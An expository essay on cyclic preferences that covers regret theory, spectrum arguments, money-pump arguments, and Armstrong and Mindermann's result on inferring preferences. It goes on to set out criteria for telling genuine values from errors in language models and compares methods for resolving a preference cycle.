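In regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982 and David Bell developed independently, people compare what they get with what they would have got from the option they turned down, and their regret grows faster than the amount they missed. Suppose it grows with the square of that amount. Someone who takes A instead of B misses out on $10 if the ball is red or white, which adds 100 for each colour, or 200 in total. Someone who takes B instead of A misses out on $20 if the ball is blue, which adds 400.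 A is therefore the better choice, and the same calculation favours B over C and C over A.

Someone who prefers the ticket that is more likely to pay more has the opposite cycle. B pays more than A on red and white, C pays more than B on red and blue, and A pays more than C on white and blue. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries with this property. They report that cycles can be the most common pattern of preferences, even after they considered explanations based on noisy but transitive choice.

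Evidence from other experiments is disputed. *Cycling with Rules of Thumb* (1999) reports strong evidence for a cycle predicted by the original version of prospect theory, in which people simplify their options before evaluating them. But *Risky decision making*, a later test of such theories, concludes that Tversky's and Loomes's experiments were not decisive, because transitive models could also explain the data. Regenwetter and colleagues tested 107 datasets, including several from research on regret, and found that only 4 differed significantly from a mixture of rankings, no more than chance would produce. These datasets combined many people's answers, though, so they can't show whether any one person's preferences were cyclic.

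Regret plausibly counts as one of Broome's justifiers, because someone can reasonably want to avoid it. But as with Maurice's cowardice, including regret in the description of each outcome doesn't change the choices between tickets, which remain cyclic.

### Whether "better than" can be cyclic

An agent's preferences could be cyclic even if the options themselves have a correct order. The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin argued in the 1990s that they may not have one, because A can be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. The main support for this view is the spectrum argument. A typical version goes as follows:

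1. Compare a year of agony with ten years of pain that is very slightly milder. Most people judge the ten years to be worse.
2. Compare those ten years with a hundred years of pain that is slightly milder again. The hundred years seem worse.
3. Continue in the same way, lowering the intensity by 1% of the original agony and making the pain last ten times as long at each step. After 99 steps, the pain is barely noticeable but lasts 10⁹⁹ years.
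4. If "worse than" is transitive, this barely noticeable pain is worse than the year of agony.
5. Yet many people judge that the year of agony is worse than a barely noticeable pain, no matter how long it lasts.

Rachels and Temkin keep these judgements and give up transitivity. Temkin explains them by arguing that the factors relevant to a comparison can depend on what is being compared. Duration determines which of two pains is worse when their intensity is similar, but intensity determines it when one pain is mild and the other is agony. The judgements have the same structure as choices between Tversky's gambles, with intensity in place of the chance of winning.

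Broome replies that transitivity is part of what comparatives mean. Ann can't be taller than Bob, Bob taller than Carl, and Carl taller than Ann, and he thinks "better than" works the same way. On this view, at least one judgement in the spectrum must be wrong. Defenders of Rachels and Temkin can answer that height is a single quantity while goodness may not be, so the comparison with height is circular.

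Other critics say which judgement they would give up. Some accept that the very long mild pain is worse than the agony, and argue that intuitions about 10⁹⁹ years are unreliable because nobody can imagine such a period. Others reject one of the steps, so they have to accept that at some point a tiny reduction in intensity outweighs any increase in duration. This seems arbitrary, but they can make it seem less so by saying that the point is vague, or that some neighbouring pains are incomparable.

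In 2006, Alex Voorhoeve and Ken Binmore argued that people judge neighbouring cases by ignoring the attribute on which the two look similar, much as Tversky's participants did. This would explain why every step seems convincing even if not every step is correct.

Even if Broome is right, an agent may still have cyclic values, though those values would be mistaken. If Rachels and Temkin are right, someone who removes a cycle from an agent's values may be removing a correct judgement.

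### The money pump

The standard argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is that they leave an agent open to exploitation. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay at least $1 to exchange any option for the one it prefers. It starts with A and $10, and a trader offers three exchanges for $1 each:

| Trade | Agent gives up | Agent receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
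| 1 | A | C | $9 |
| 2 | C | B | $8 |
| 3 | B | A | $7 |

The agent gets something it prefers in every trade, but ends up with the A it started with and $3 less. Tversky relies on this argument and calls transitivity one of the most compelling principles of rational behaviour.

The money-pump argument needs several assumptions. In a comment on *a confusion about preference orderings*, a reader points out that the agent must still prefer each new option after paying the fee, and that earlier trades must not change its preferences. The traveller with a conference and a wedding doesn't meet the second condition, because being back in A on Sunday is different from being there on Monday.

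The essay itself observes that going around a cycle does no harm on its own. If A, B and C include everything the agent cares about, it has lost nothing when it returns to A. It loses only if it also cares about money and can't get the fees back. The argument therefore depends on a further preference and a fact about the world, and an agent could take both into account when it plans.

An agent that prefers C to A need not make that exchange every time someone offers it, because it can plan ahead. An agent with an ordinary ranking may accept something worse now to reach something better later, so it may also refuse an improvement that leads to a loss. The essay compares this to reinforcement learning, which distinguishes the reward for being in a state from the long-term value of going there.

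The agent can avoid the pump by planning ahead if it knows that the trader will make these three offers and will leave as soon as the agent refuses one. If it reached the third offer, it would exchange B for A. Accepting the second would therefore leave it with A and $7, which it likes less than C and $9, so it plans to refuse the second offer. It accepts the first and keeps C, which it prefers to A even after paying $1.

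### A pump that works despite foresight

Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends the argument with a pump that exploits foresight. Wlodek Rabinowicz had shown in 2000 that a pump could work against agents who plan ahead, and he and Gustafsson published a simpler version in 2020. The agent again starts with A, and would rather keep A and lose $1 than have B. The trader presents these choices:

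1. Pay $1 to keep A and end the trading, or continue.
2. Exchange A for B and end the trading, or continue.
3. Exchange A for C, or keep A.

An agent that plans ahead reasons backwards from the last choice, where it would take C because it prefers C to A. If it continued at the second choice, it would end up with C, so it would take B instead. If it continued at the start, it would end up with B, so it pays $1 to keep A. But it could have kept A for free by turning down every offer.

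One response is that the agent should decide at the start to refuse every offer and stick to that plan. Gustafsson rejects this, arguing that the rational choice at any point depends only on what the agent can still bring about, not on its earlier plans or refusals. At the last choice, the agent can have either A or C, and it prefers C.

Elliott Thornley challenges this assumption in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), arguing that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid strategies that are worse by their own standards. The theorems usually cited show, for example, that preferences satisfying certain axioms can be represented by a utility function, but not that an agent will be worse off if it violates those axioms.

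The post's main example is an agent with incomplete preferences. It prefers A to A minus $1 but has no preference between either of them and B. It might therefore exchange A for B, and then B for A minus $1. Thornley suggests that the agent can avoid this with a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, it refuses A minus $1. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it has none between B and A minus $1.

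The policy also protects the cyclic agent from Gustafsson's pump, but only by making it override one of the preferences in its cycle. An agent that has refused to pay $1 can't take B, because it prefers A minus $1 to B. Having turned down B, it can't take C either, so it keeps A without paying, even though C is available and it prefers C to A. Thornley's argument is therefore a better defence of incomplete preferences than of cyclic ones.

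Cycles also cause a problem for planning that doesn't depend on traders. A footnote in *a confusion about preference orderings* suggests that the real objection to cycles may be that they leave a planner with no clear goal. If an agent with cyclic preferences over A, B and C can have any of the three, it will prefer another option to whichever one it chooses.

### From exploitable to irrational

Even a successful pump doesn't show that the agent's way of choosing is bad. Tversky doubts that his participants were irrational, because comparing complex options thoroughly takes effort and a simple rule may serve people well in most situations. Such a rule fails when someone designs the options to exploit it, as he did and as shops can. In another of his examples, a buyer who wants a basic car for $2,089 accepts one accessory after another, since each adds little to the price, until the car costs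 $2,593. The buyer may then prefer the basic model.

An agent with cyclic preferences that trades with strangers all day has a strong reason to protect itself from exploitation, while one that answers questions about ethics may never meet anyone who could exploit it. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* suggests that competition may lead agents to make their preferences more consistent. That would explain why some cycles disappear, but it wouldn't show that those cycles were mistakes.

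Some defenders of the argument see the pump as a sign that the agent's preferences conflict, whether or not anyone will exploit them. On this view the conflict is a defect, just as a contradiction in someone's beliefs is a defect even if nobody notices it. The pump shows that the agent can't satisfy its preferences over A, B and C while also avoiding a pointless loss of money. But it doesn't show which of these two aims the agent should give up. An agent could decide that the cycle matters more to it than the fees.

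Exploitability can therefore be a good reason to revise a cycle, but it isn't evidence that the cycle was an elicitation artefact. A money pump works only if the agent makes the same choices when money is at stake, and it can work equally well whether those choices come from a considered value or from a habit of picking the first option.

### What "genuine" could mean for a learned agent

A cycle could be genuine in the sense that the agent has a stable disposition to choose in a cycle across prompts, occasions and similar options. The best evidence for this is successful prediction. Ranyard and colleagues, for example, used people's other choices to predict which of them would have cyclic majorities. An analyst could use a language model's answers to one set of dilemmas to predict a cycle in another set with new names and wording. But a cycle caused by stable confusion about city populations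 would also be predictable, so a stable disposition isn't necessarily a value.

In a more demanding sense, an agent has cyclic values only if it endorses a reason for them. Most of Tversky's participants said that people's preferences are and should be transitive. When one of them was shown the intransitive choices, he or she said "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but called the threshold rule "a reasonable way to make choices" once it was explained. This participant rejected the cycle but endorsed the rule that produces it. An analyst who asked only about the cycle would call it an error, but might call it a value after asking only about the rule. It is better to show the agent both and ask which it would give up.

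For a language model, endorsement is weak evidence unless the stated reason also predicts the model's choices. Another of Tversky's participants explained in an interview that he chose the larger prize when the chances of winning were close and the better chance when they were far apart, which matched what he had done. Tversky also tested the rule by changing the gambles. With the original set, 13 of 36 new students met the criterion for a cycle. When he doubled the differences in chance, making them harder to ignore, only 6 did. An analyst could ask a model what rule it follows, build options for which that rule predicts no cycle, and check whether the cycle disappears. If it doesn't, the stated rule probably isn't the reason for the model's choices.

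Finally, a cycle could be genuine because something inside the agent represents the comparison and guides its behaviour. To show this in a language model, researchers would have to find a pattern of internal activity that tracks which option the model favours, then alter that pattern and see whether the choice changes as expected. They would also have to check that the same pattern guides the model when it acts on a task, not only when it answers questions about its preferences.

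Evidence from a model's internals could also help to distinguish between mechanisms. If a model gives each option a single score and always picks the higher one, its choices can form a cycle only if the scores change between comparisons, whereas a model that weighs differences between attributes can produce a cycle even if it represents each option the same way every time. Most language models process text from left to right, so their representation of the first option can't depend on the second. Researchers should therefore look for the comparison after the model has processed both options. Finding it would show how the model reaches its cyclic choices, but researchers would still need a reason to count those choices as values rather than errors.

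## Criteria for separating values from errors

An observer can't tell from behaviour alone why an agent's preferences are cyclic. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) explains why by dividing an agent into a reward function and a planner. The reward function represents what the agent wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's skill, bias and carelessness. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts from it.

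"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. This is because the planner can ignore the rewards and do whatever the agent does. So even a complete record of the agent's behaviour in every situation does not rule out any reward function.

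Suppose an agent always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. All of these explanations fit:

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| A = 1, B = 0, C = −1 | Picks the higher reward, except between C and A |
| B = 1, C = 0, A = −1 | Picks the higher reward, except between A and B |
| C = 1, A = 0, B = −1 | Picks the higher reward, except between B and C |
| 1 for A against B, for B against C and for C against A; otherwise 0 | Always picks the higher reward |
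| 0 for everything | Gives these three answers whatever the rewards are |
| 1 for B against A, for C against B and for A against C; otherwise 0 | Always picks the lower reward |

Three of the explanations combine a consistent ranking with one mistake, and each ranks a different option first. The explanation in which the agent plans without error needs each option's reward to depend on what it is compared with, which amounts to treating the same option as a different one for each alternative. The choices themselves are no evidence against an agent that wants nothing, or one that always chooses what it wants less, though both seem absurd.

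Scientists often prefer the simplest of several competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits the agent's behaviour is enough to compute that behaviour, so the pair's program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The absurd pairs come close to this minimum, since "reward whatever the agent does" adds only about a line of code.

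A realistic explanation has to specify how strong each bias is and where it applies. For example, people pay more or less for goods after seeing an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Details like these lengthen the program that encodes the explanation, so a preference for simplicity favours an absurd explanation. Simplicity also can't be used to tell a reward function from its opposite, because reversing both the rewards and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program.

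Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd pairs are among the simplest, given a reasonable programming language, but they argue only informally that realistic pairs are more complex. If they were wrong about that, the two kinds of pair would be about equally simple, and simplicity still wouldn't favour the realistic explanation.

The observer lacks what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. A debiasing criterion is a stated rule for counting part of an agent's behaviour as error rather than preference. It is itself a normative assumption and needs its own defence. Evidence from inside a model could rule out some of the explanations in the table, but it wouldn't replace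 such an assumption.

### Invariance under irrelevant changes

One criterion counts a cycle as an error if it disappears when the analyst changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options or their labels. These shouldn't matter because a preference between two outcomes should concern the outcomes. If an agent chooses a clinic, the same clinic gets built whether the prompt called it Option A or Option K, so building it can't satisfy a preference for one label over the other.

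This defence also suggests that a change is irrelevant if the feature it alters no longer matters after the agent gets what it chose. An option's position in a list no longer matters then, but the urgency of a request still does because it affects how useful a short answer is. So an assistant that prefers short answers only when a request sounds urgent isn't making a mistake, even though its preference changes with the wording.

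Maurice's cowardice also matters afterwards, because he has to live with having turned down the mountains, but Herb could say the same about his hatred of certain pairings. The criterion works well for letters and list positions, but it doesn't determine which feelings count as justifiers.

Nor does a cycle become a value by surviving the test, since a stable confusion about city populations would survive it too.

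### A known mechanism of error

We have a stronger reason to call a choice a mistake if we know how it went wrong. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) specify ways an agent might go wrong, such as having false beliefs or giving too much weight to immediate rewards, rather than assuming that all its errors are random. They infer the agent's biases and preferences together.

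Suppose someone sets out for a vegetarian café every evening but buys doughnuts at a shop on the way. An observer who allows only for random errors will conclude that this person prefers doughnuts, because random errors wouldn't happen every evening. An observer who allows for temptation can also consider that the person prefers the café but gives in when doughnuts are close. If the person sometimes takes a longer route to avoid the shop, temptation becomes the better explanation.

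The method avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result by limiting the possible planners in advance. For preference cycles, these might include planners that give the first option a bonus, lapse at random or tend to ignore small differences. Reversing the order of the options in every pair, or widening the differences between them, helps to tell these planners apart.

But if the real bias isn't on the list, the method will treat its effects as preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a wrong model of someone's rewards can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

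Finding the mechanism behind a choice also doesn't show that the choice is an error, because every choice has one. Tversky's employer had a good reason to ignore small differences in test scores. One way to narrow the criterion is to count a choice as a mistake only if the agent misunderstood what its options would lead to. The model that confuses city populations would then be making a mistake, but Maurice would not, since he knows exactly what each of his choices involves. However, this criterion would miss the doughnut case, because someone who gives in to temptation may fully understand the consequences.

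### The agent's own correction

The statistician Leonard Savage found that his choices between gambles broke one of his own axioms. He reversed one of the choices and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether other people do the same.

The 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, first chose which of 18 rules they wanted to follow. Six were standard axioms, including transitivity, and six were the opposites of those axioms. The opposite of transitivity was that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A. The other six were meaningless rules that made these pairs harder to notice. Participants had a financial reason to answer honestly, because a rule they selected could later be used to make a choice for them that determined their earnings.

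Most participants (83%) selected transitivity as a rule, while 11% selected its opposite. They then made 33 choices between gambles that earlier experiments had used to provoke violations. Finally, they saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had selected. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
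|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Opposite of transitivity | 22 | 0% | 50% | 23% | 27% |
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| All six opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |

The opposite rules control for obedience. If participants had changed their choices only to please the experimenters, they would have done so for both kinds of rule. For transitivity, nobody changed their choices to fit the opposite rule. Most people who noticed that they had broken transitivity therefore seem to have thought they had made a mistake.

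The sample is small, though, and the result doesn't hold equally well for every axiom. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the data because the original tests treated repeated answers from the same person as independent. After the corrections, participants were significantly more willing to revise their choices to fit an axiom than to fit its opposite for only two axioms, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The second requires that someone who picks an option from three would still pick it if one of the other two were removed. Bayle and colleagues confirmed the result for this axiom with 451 new participants, although the effects were smaller. They didn't retest transitivity, because too few people select and then violate its opposite, so the evidence for transitivity still comes from 41 conflicts in one laboratory.

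People can also revise their choices without much conviction. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran an online study of 500 people on the independence axiom, according to which a preference between two gambles should survive mixing both with the same third gamble. Participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31% of conflicts, and changed them to fit its opposite equally often. Participants who scored below average on a reasoning test changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped the axiom (36% against 17%), while those who scored above average did each about equally often. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that both main approaches to this question involve some sort of "education" or "preaching".

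Compliance is a greater problem with language models. Developers train them to follow instructions and accept corrections, so a model may treat a message that points out a cycle as a request to remove it. The model also loses nothing by agreeing, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants could end up with a gamble they didn't want.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) provides indirect evidence of how easily a prompt can change a model's output. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated from Chinese. A panel of other models compared the results without seeing the prompts. Adding an appeal to perform well improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The study didn't ask models to correct their preferences, but a model that responds this readily to an appeal for effort may respond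 as readily to an appeal for consistency.

An analyst can adapt Nielsen and Rehbeck's control by showing the model the opposite rule in the same neutral language and counting how often it changes its answers to fit. Revisions that remove the cycle are evidence that the model regards it as a mistake only if they occur more often than this. The analyst can also present a new triple with the same structure later in the conversation, without mentioning consistency, to see whether the model applies the correction unprompted. Repeating the questions in a new conversation is less informative, because most models would have no memory of the correction.

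A sincere correction may still not produce a ranking. If a model drops its preference for C over A in one conversation and for B over C in another, it rejects the cycle without settling on an order. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgements of their own values change with question order, and that an argument can persuade someone to reverse an earlier view of what is rational. An agent's correction is therefore useful evidence, but how strong that evidence is depends on how the agent came to make the correction.

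### Agreement between choice and approval

A preference is stronger evidence of what an agent values if the agent both acts on it and approves of it. Maurice chooses mountaineering over staying at home and can explain why he thinks this is right. Someone with a gambling habit may keep betting while wishing to stop, which is a reason to doubt that the choices express their values.

People often break rules they sincerely approve of. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory study, people who had selected an axiom were no better at following it. They broke it in 30% of cases, compared with 24% for those who hadn't selected it, a difference that could be due to chance. A mismatch between approval and behaviour may therefore mean that someone failed to apply a principle they hold, or that the principle doesn't capture what they care about.

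The answer also depends on what the analyst asks the agent to approve. Maurice might approve of each of his three choices and also of transitivity as a general rule. Savage gave priority to the rule, but a person could reasonably give priority to the choices and decide that the rule has exceptions.

A language model's approval of its own choices is weaker independent evidence that they reflect its values than a person's approval would be. The same training shapes both what the model chooses and what it says about its choices, so the two may agree because developers rewarded both. Training may also make them disagree. Suppose developers teach a model to say that it values everyone equally, but the model reliably spares executives rather than athletes. Its stated disapproval of ranking people by occupation doesn't make those choices random or harmless. Someone who wants to respect the model's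 considered views has reason to take the disapproval seriously, but someone who wants to predict what the model will do should look mainly at its choices.

### Prediction in new settings

If an agent values something, that value should help predict what the agent does in other settings, whereas an artefact of a survey question should matter much less outside surveys. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, by Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), tests this with its Preference-Behavior Model. Like Armstrong and Mindermann's work, the study separates what an agent wants from how it chooses, but it restricts both to specific forms.

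The preference part scores an outcome, up to a constant factor, as

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE.

X is the agent's own earnings, Y is its partner's and E is the effect on the environment. The weights m, q and e measure how much the agent cares about money, inequality and the environment, and a is the share of its concern for money that goes to its partner. For example, contributing one token might cost the agent 0.4 tokens overall and give its partner 0.6. If only earnings matter, an agent with a = 0 won't contribute, but one with a = 0.5 will, because half of 0.6 is more than half of 0.4.

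The behavioural part allows five departures from ideal choice. The agent may give future rounds less weight, look only one round ahead, choose imprecisely between actions of similar value, tend to repeat or avoid its last action, or occasionally choose at random. Without these allowances, the analyst might mistake poor planning for selfishness, since an agent that doesn't see the later benefits of contributing will contribute little even if it cares about its partner. Abels and colleagues estimate all the parameters together, starting from a mild presumption that the agent plans well.

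They applied the model to Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games against a partner who followed a rule stated in the prompt:

- In the public goods game, players decide how much to contribute to a fund that benefits both of them.
- In the collective-risk dilemma, both may lose money if their combined contributions fall below a threshold.
- In the common-pool resource dilemma, players draw on a shared stock that can collapse.

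Each game lasted one to five rounds. The models also answered questions from 15 standard or newly designed preference tests, such as how to divide money between themselves and someone else.

Without instructions about what to value, the models seemed more generous in the tests than in the games. In the tests, they weighted their own and their partner's earnings about equally and put substantial weight on the environment. In the games, they put almost no weight on their partner's earnings and less weight on the environment than in the tests. Predictions based on the tests underestimated how much the models would earn for themselves, even in the final round, where poor planning for later rounds can't be the explanation.

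Predictions from one game to another were more accurate. Abels and colleagues also gave the models 24 written profiles, such as caring only about the environment, and fitted the Preference-Behavior Model separately to each profile in each game. When they applied the fitted model to a different game, it usually predicted choices at least as well as an ideal planner with the instructed values. This comparison somewhat favours the fitted model, because the ideal planner doesn't account for variability in choices. They also transferred habits such as repetition along with the preferences, so successful prediction doesn't show that the preferences were responsible.

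The agreement between games also depends partly on the instructions, because the correlations compare estimates across the written profiles. A model that followed its instructions fairly well in both games would show high correlations whatever it valued without them. Even the instructed values were not recovered equally well in every game. For the profile that cared only about the environment, the intended weight on the environment was 1, but the average estimate was 0.88 in the public goods game, 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma. The models may have followed the instruction less closely in the common-pool dilemma, or the formula may have described their choices there less well.

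Abels and colleagues acknowledge that estimating preferences and behaviour together doesn't separate them uniquely. Their method also can't represent a cycle as a preference, because it gives each outcome a single score, so it has to attribute the cycle to noise or to one of the behavioural mechanisms. To test whether a cycle is a value, an analyst would need to fit a rival model whose rewards depend on which outcomes are being compared, and see which model better predicts choices in a new game. A fair test needs new choices because the rival model has more freedom to fit the original ones.

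Zhou and Ackerman's experiment shows that even consistent preferences can fail to predict action. They asked each model to choose between outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. A single ranking predicted the choices with an average accuracy of 94% on pairs left out of the fit. They then told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its essay or translation won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The result did not change when the outcomes were further apart in the ranking, or when the models could reason before writing essays.

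Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices shouldn't count as evidence of motivation in other contexts. But the rankings aren't necessarily artefacts. A model may not believe that the sponsor exists, or it may have learned to do similar work regardless of who benefits. Some outcomes did affect the writing. When success would fund something harmful, the judges preferred that work to work with nothing at stake only 40.5% of the time. The models had probably learned in training to avoid such causes, so some values may influence how a model does a task while others affect only its answers to questions about preferences.

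A real value can fail to predict an agent's behaviour in a new setting if that setting gives the agent no reason to act on it. An error can also predict behaviour in a new setting, since a model that confuses city populations may do so again when it decides where to open a shop.

### Whether there is a consistent agent underneath

Economists who try to remove errors from people's choices often assume that consistent preferences lie underneath. In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this practice, which they call preference purification. They argue that it treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe that such an agent exists.

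"Preference purification and the inner rational agent" (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a cafeteria customer who chooses whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the display. Even with perfect attention, memory and powers of reasoning, he might still find cake more tempting when he saw it first. This wouldn't involve any error in his reasoning, so better reasoning wouldn't necessarily give him the same preference in both displays.

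The objection applies at least as strongly to a language model. Training adjusts a model to produce certain outputs, but does not guarantee that a single ranking of outcomes underlies them. If an analyst removes the order effect, random errors and the effects of wording, and then reports a consistent ranking, the consistency may come from the method.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied the same year that purification can be a way to estimate what someone would prefer with better information and fewer distortions, which doesn't require a literal agent inside the person. This reply works when the person would have a definite preference under those conditions, as would someone who chose a medicine after misreading the label. It helps less with the cafeteria, where the customer has all the relevant information.

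Nielsen and Rehbeck's results suggest instead that when people revise their own choices after seeing a conflict, the standard comes from the actual person rather than a hypothetical one. But this covers only the conflicts that people choose to resolve, and they left more than a third of the conflicts unresolved.

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed another approach, which is to discard only choices for which there is independent evidence of a mistake, and to accept that the rest may conflict. Its drawback is that some cycles will remain, but it answers Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden most directly because it doesn't assume that a consistent ranking will be left. An analyst can call a model's preference for whichever option comes first a mistake without claiming to know what the model would choose if it were perfectly rational.

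### When the criteria conflict

The table shows what each criterion would normally imply about a cycle from a given source. "No error" means only that the criterion gives no reason to call the agent's choices mistaken.

| Source of the cycle | Invariance | Known mechanism | Own correction | Choice and approval | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order, labels or question format | Error | Error | Error, if revisions exceed the control | Usually error | Error, once the format changes |
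| Chance answers to near ties | Error, since repetition removes it | Error | Unclear | Unclear | Error |
| Mixture of rankings | No error | Unclear | Unclear; may vary with the ranking drawn | Unclear | No error for choice rates; poor for single choices |
| Descriptions that are too coarse | No error | No error by the agent | No error; the agent may supply the missing detail | No error | No error, once the description includes the detail |
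| Stable confusion about facts | No error | Error | Error, once the agent learns the facts | No error until then | No error |
| Values that depend on the comparison | No error | No error | No error, if the agent keeps its choices | No error | No error, where the same reasons apply |

When the criteria conflict, an analyst should weigh them rather than count how many favour each side. A preference that rests on a stable confusion about facts passes the tests of invariance, approval and prediction, but it is still an error. Finding the false belief outweighs all three results, because the belief explains them.

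Some other conflicts have a fairly clear resolution. If a model defends a cycle eloquently but the cycle disappears when the labels change, the defence is probably a rationalisation, since it doesn't mention the labels that controlled the choices. If a cycle survives every change of wording but doesn't predict the model's actions, the analyst can report a stable pattern in its answers but shouldn't assume that the pattern will guide what it does. If the model gives up a cycle far more often than it gives in to the opposite rule, the cycle is probably a mistake by the model's own standards, although the analyst may still not know which of the three choices it would change.

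The hardest case is a cycle that survives rewording, reflects no false belief and predicts new choices, in an agent that also says it wants its preferences to be transitive. Further measurements may only make the conflict between the agent's choices and its principle clearer. Savage's example supports giving priority to the principle, while Maurice's supports the choices. The analyst should report both the cycle and the stated principle, state which assumption would make the cycle an error, and record the cycle as a possible value until someone can defend that assumption for that agent.

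## Choosing for an agent whose preferences remain cyclic

Sometimes people have to act on an agent's preferences before anyone knows whether a cycle is a value or an error. Suppose a developer wants to give a language model whichever of three tasks it likes best, and the model's choices still form a cycle after every test:

| Comparison | Log-odds | Choice rate |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 95% |
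| B over C | 2 | 88% |
| C over A | 1 | 73% |

The rates sum to 2.56, so with enough trials the developer can also rule out a mixture of orderings. Whichever task the developer picks, the model prefers one of the others. A resolution method turns such preferences into a ranking, a partial ranking or a rule for choosing, and the main methods disagree even about these three tasks.

### Three answers to one cycle

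The simplest method is to delete the weakest preference. Without the preference for C over A, the model prefers A to B and B to C, which gives the ranking A, B, C. Deleting either of the other two preferences would also break the cycle, but would discard a stronger one.

Hodge decomposition keeps all three preferences and splits each into a consistent part and a cyclic part, as Singh and Davidov do when they test for cycles. It first gives each task a score, which is its average log-odds against all three tasks, counting zero against itself. A beats B by 3 and loses to C by 1, so it scores (3 − 1)/3 = 2/3. B scores (2 − 3)/3 = −1/3, and C scores (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3. The differences between these scores are the consistent part, and the rest is cyclic:

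| Comparison | Log-odds | Consistent part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B over C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C over A | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Sum of squares | 14 | 2 | 12 |

This method ranks A first, with B and C tied for second. The cyclic part accounts for 12 of the 14 units of squared strength, or 86%.

A third method treats the log-odds as payoffs in a game. Two players each secretly pick a task, and the one whose task the model prefers wins the log-odds from the other. A player who always picks the same task will lose to an opponent who notices, so the best strategy is to pick at random, with probabilities of 1/3 for A, 1/6 for B and 1/2 for C. Against this strategy, picking A wins 3 one time in six and loses 1 half the time, which averages to zero. B and C also average zero, so no task beats the strategy.

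C came last in the first method and joint last in the second, but the game chooses it most often.

### Why the answers differ

In the game, each task's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. C has the highest probability, 1/2, because only B beats it, and B is a risky pick because it loses to A by 3. If that margin rose to 6, C's probability would rise to 2/3 and A's would fall from 1/3 to 2/9, whereas A's score in the Hodge decomposition would rise from 2/3 to 5/3.

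Deleting the weakest preference to break the cycle assumes that the model has a ranking and that one of its three preferences is a mistake, most likely the weakest. This is plausible when the weakest preference is close to a tie, but a choice rate of 73% over thousands of trials isn't close to a tie. A strong preference can also be mistaken, for example when the model is consistently confused about city populations.

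A developer who uses the scores from the Hodge decomposition as the model's true preferences assumes that the error is spread across all three comparisons. Least squares, which produces these scores, works well if each log-odds is a difference in scores plus an independent error, and the errors are all about the same size. In this example, the errors would all be 2 and point the same way around the loop, while the largest difference in scores is 1, so the developer would have to believe that the model's errors are larger than its preferences.

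The game assumes that the cycle reflects the model's real preferences and that the chosen option will face a rival. The second assumption suits a company whose chatbot's answers will be compared with a competitor's, but a model that receives a task has no opponent. Log-odds also measure how reliably the model picks one task over another, which may differ from how much it would benefit from getting that task. A random draw is also a gamble, and the model might prefer to avoid gambles.

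Doubling all three log-odds, as a lower sampling temperature can, would change none of the three answers. Using choice rates instead of log-odds changes two of them. If the payoffs are the amounts by which the rates exceed 50%, the game's probabilities become about 0.358, 0.217 and 0.425. Least squares then puts B slightly ahead of C, so their tie depended on the scale. The weakest preference is the same on either scale.

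### Minimal edits to a preference graph

With more options, cycles can overlap, so deleting one preference may break several of them. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* studies a version of this problem in which every preference counts equally. It measures the distance between a preference graph and a ranking by counting the arrows that must be added or removed to turn the graph into the ranking, so reversing an arrow counts as two edits.

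The essay's first algorithm, EGEDmin, checks every possible ranking and keeps all those at the smallest distance. Ten options have about 3.6 million rankings and 15 have more than a trillion, so the search quickly becomes impractical.

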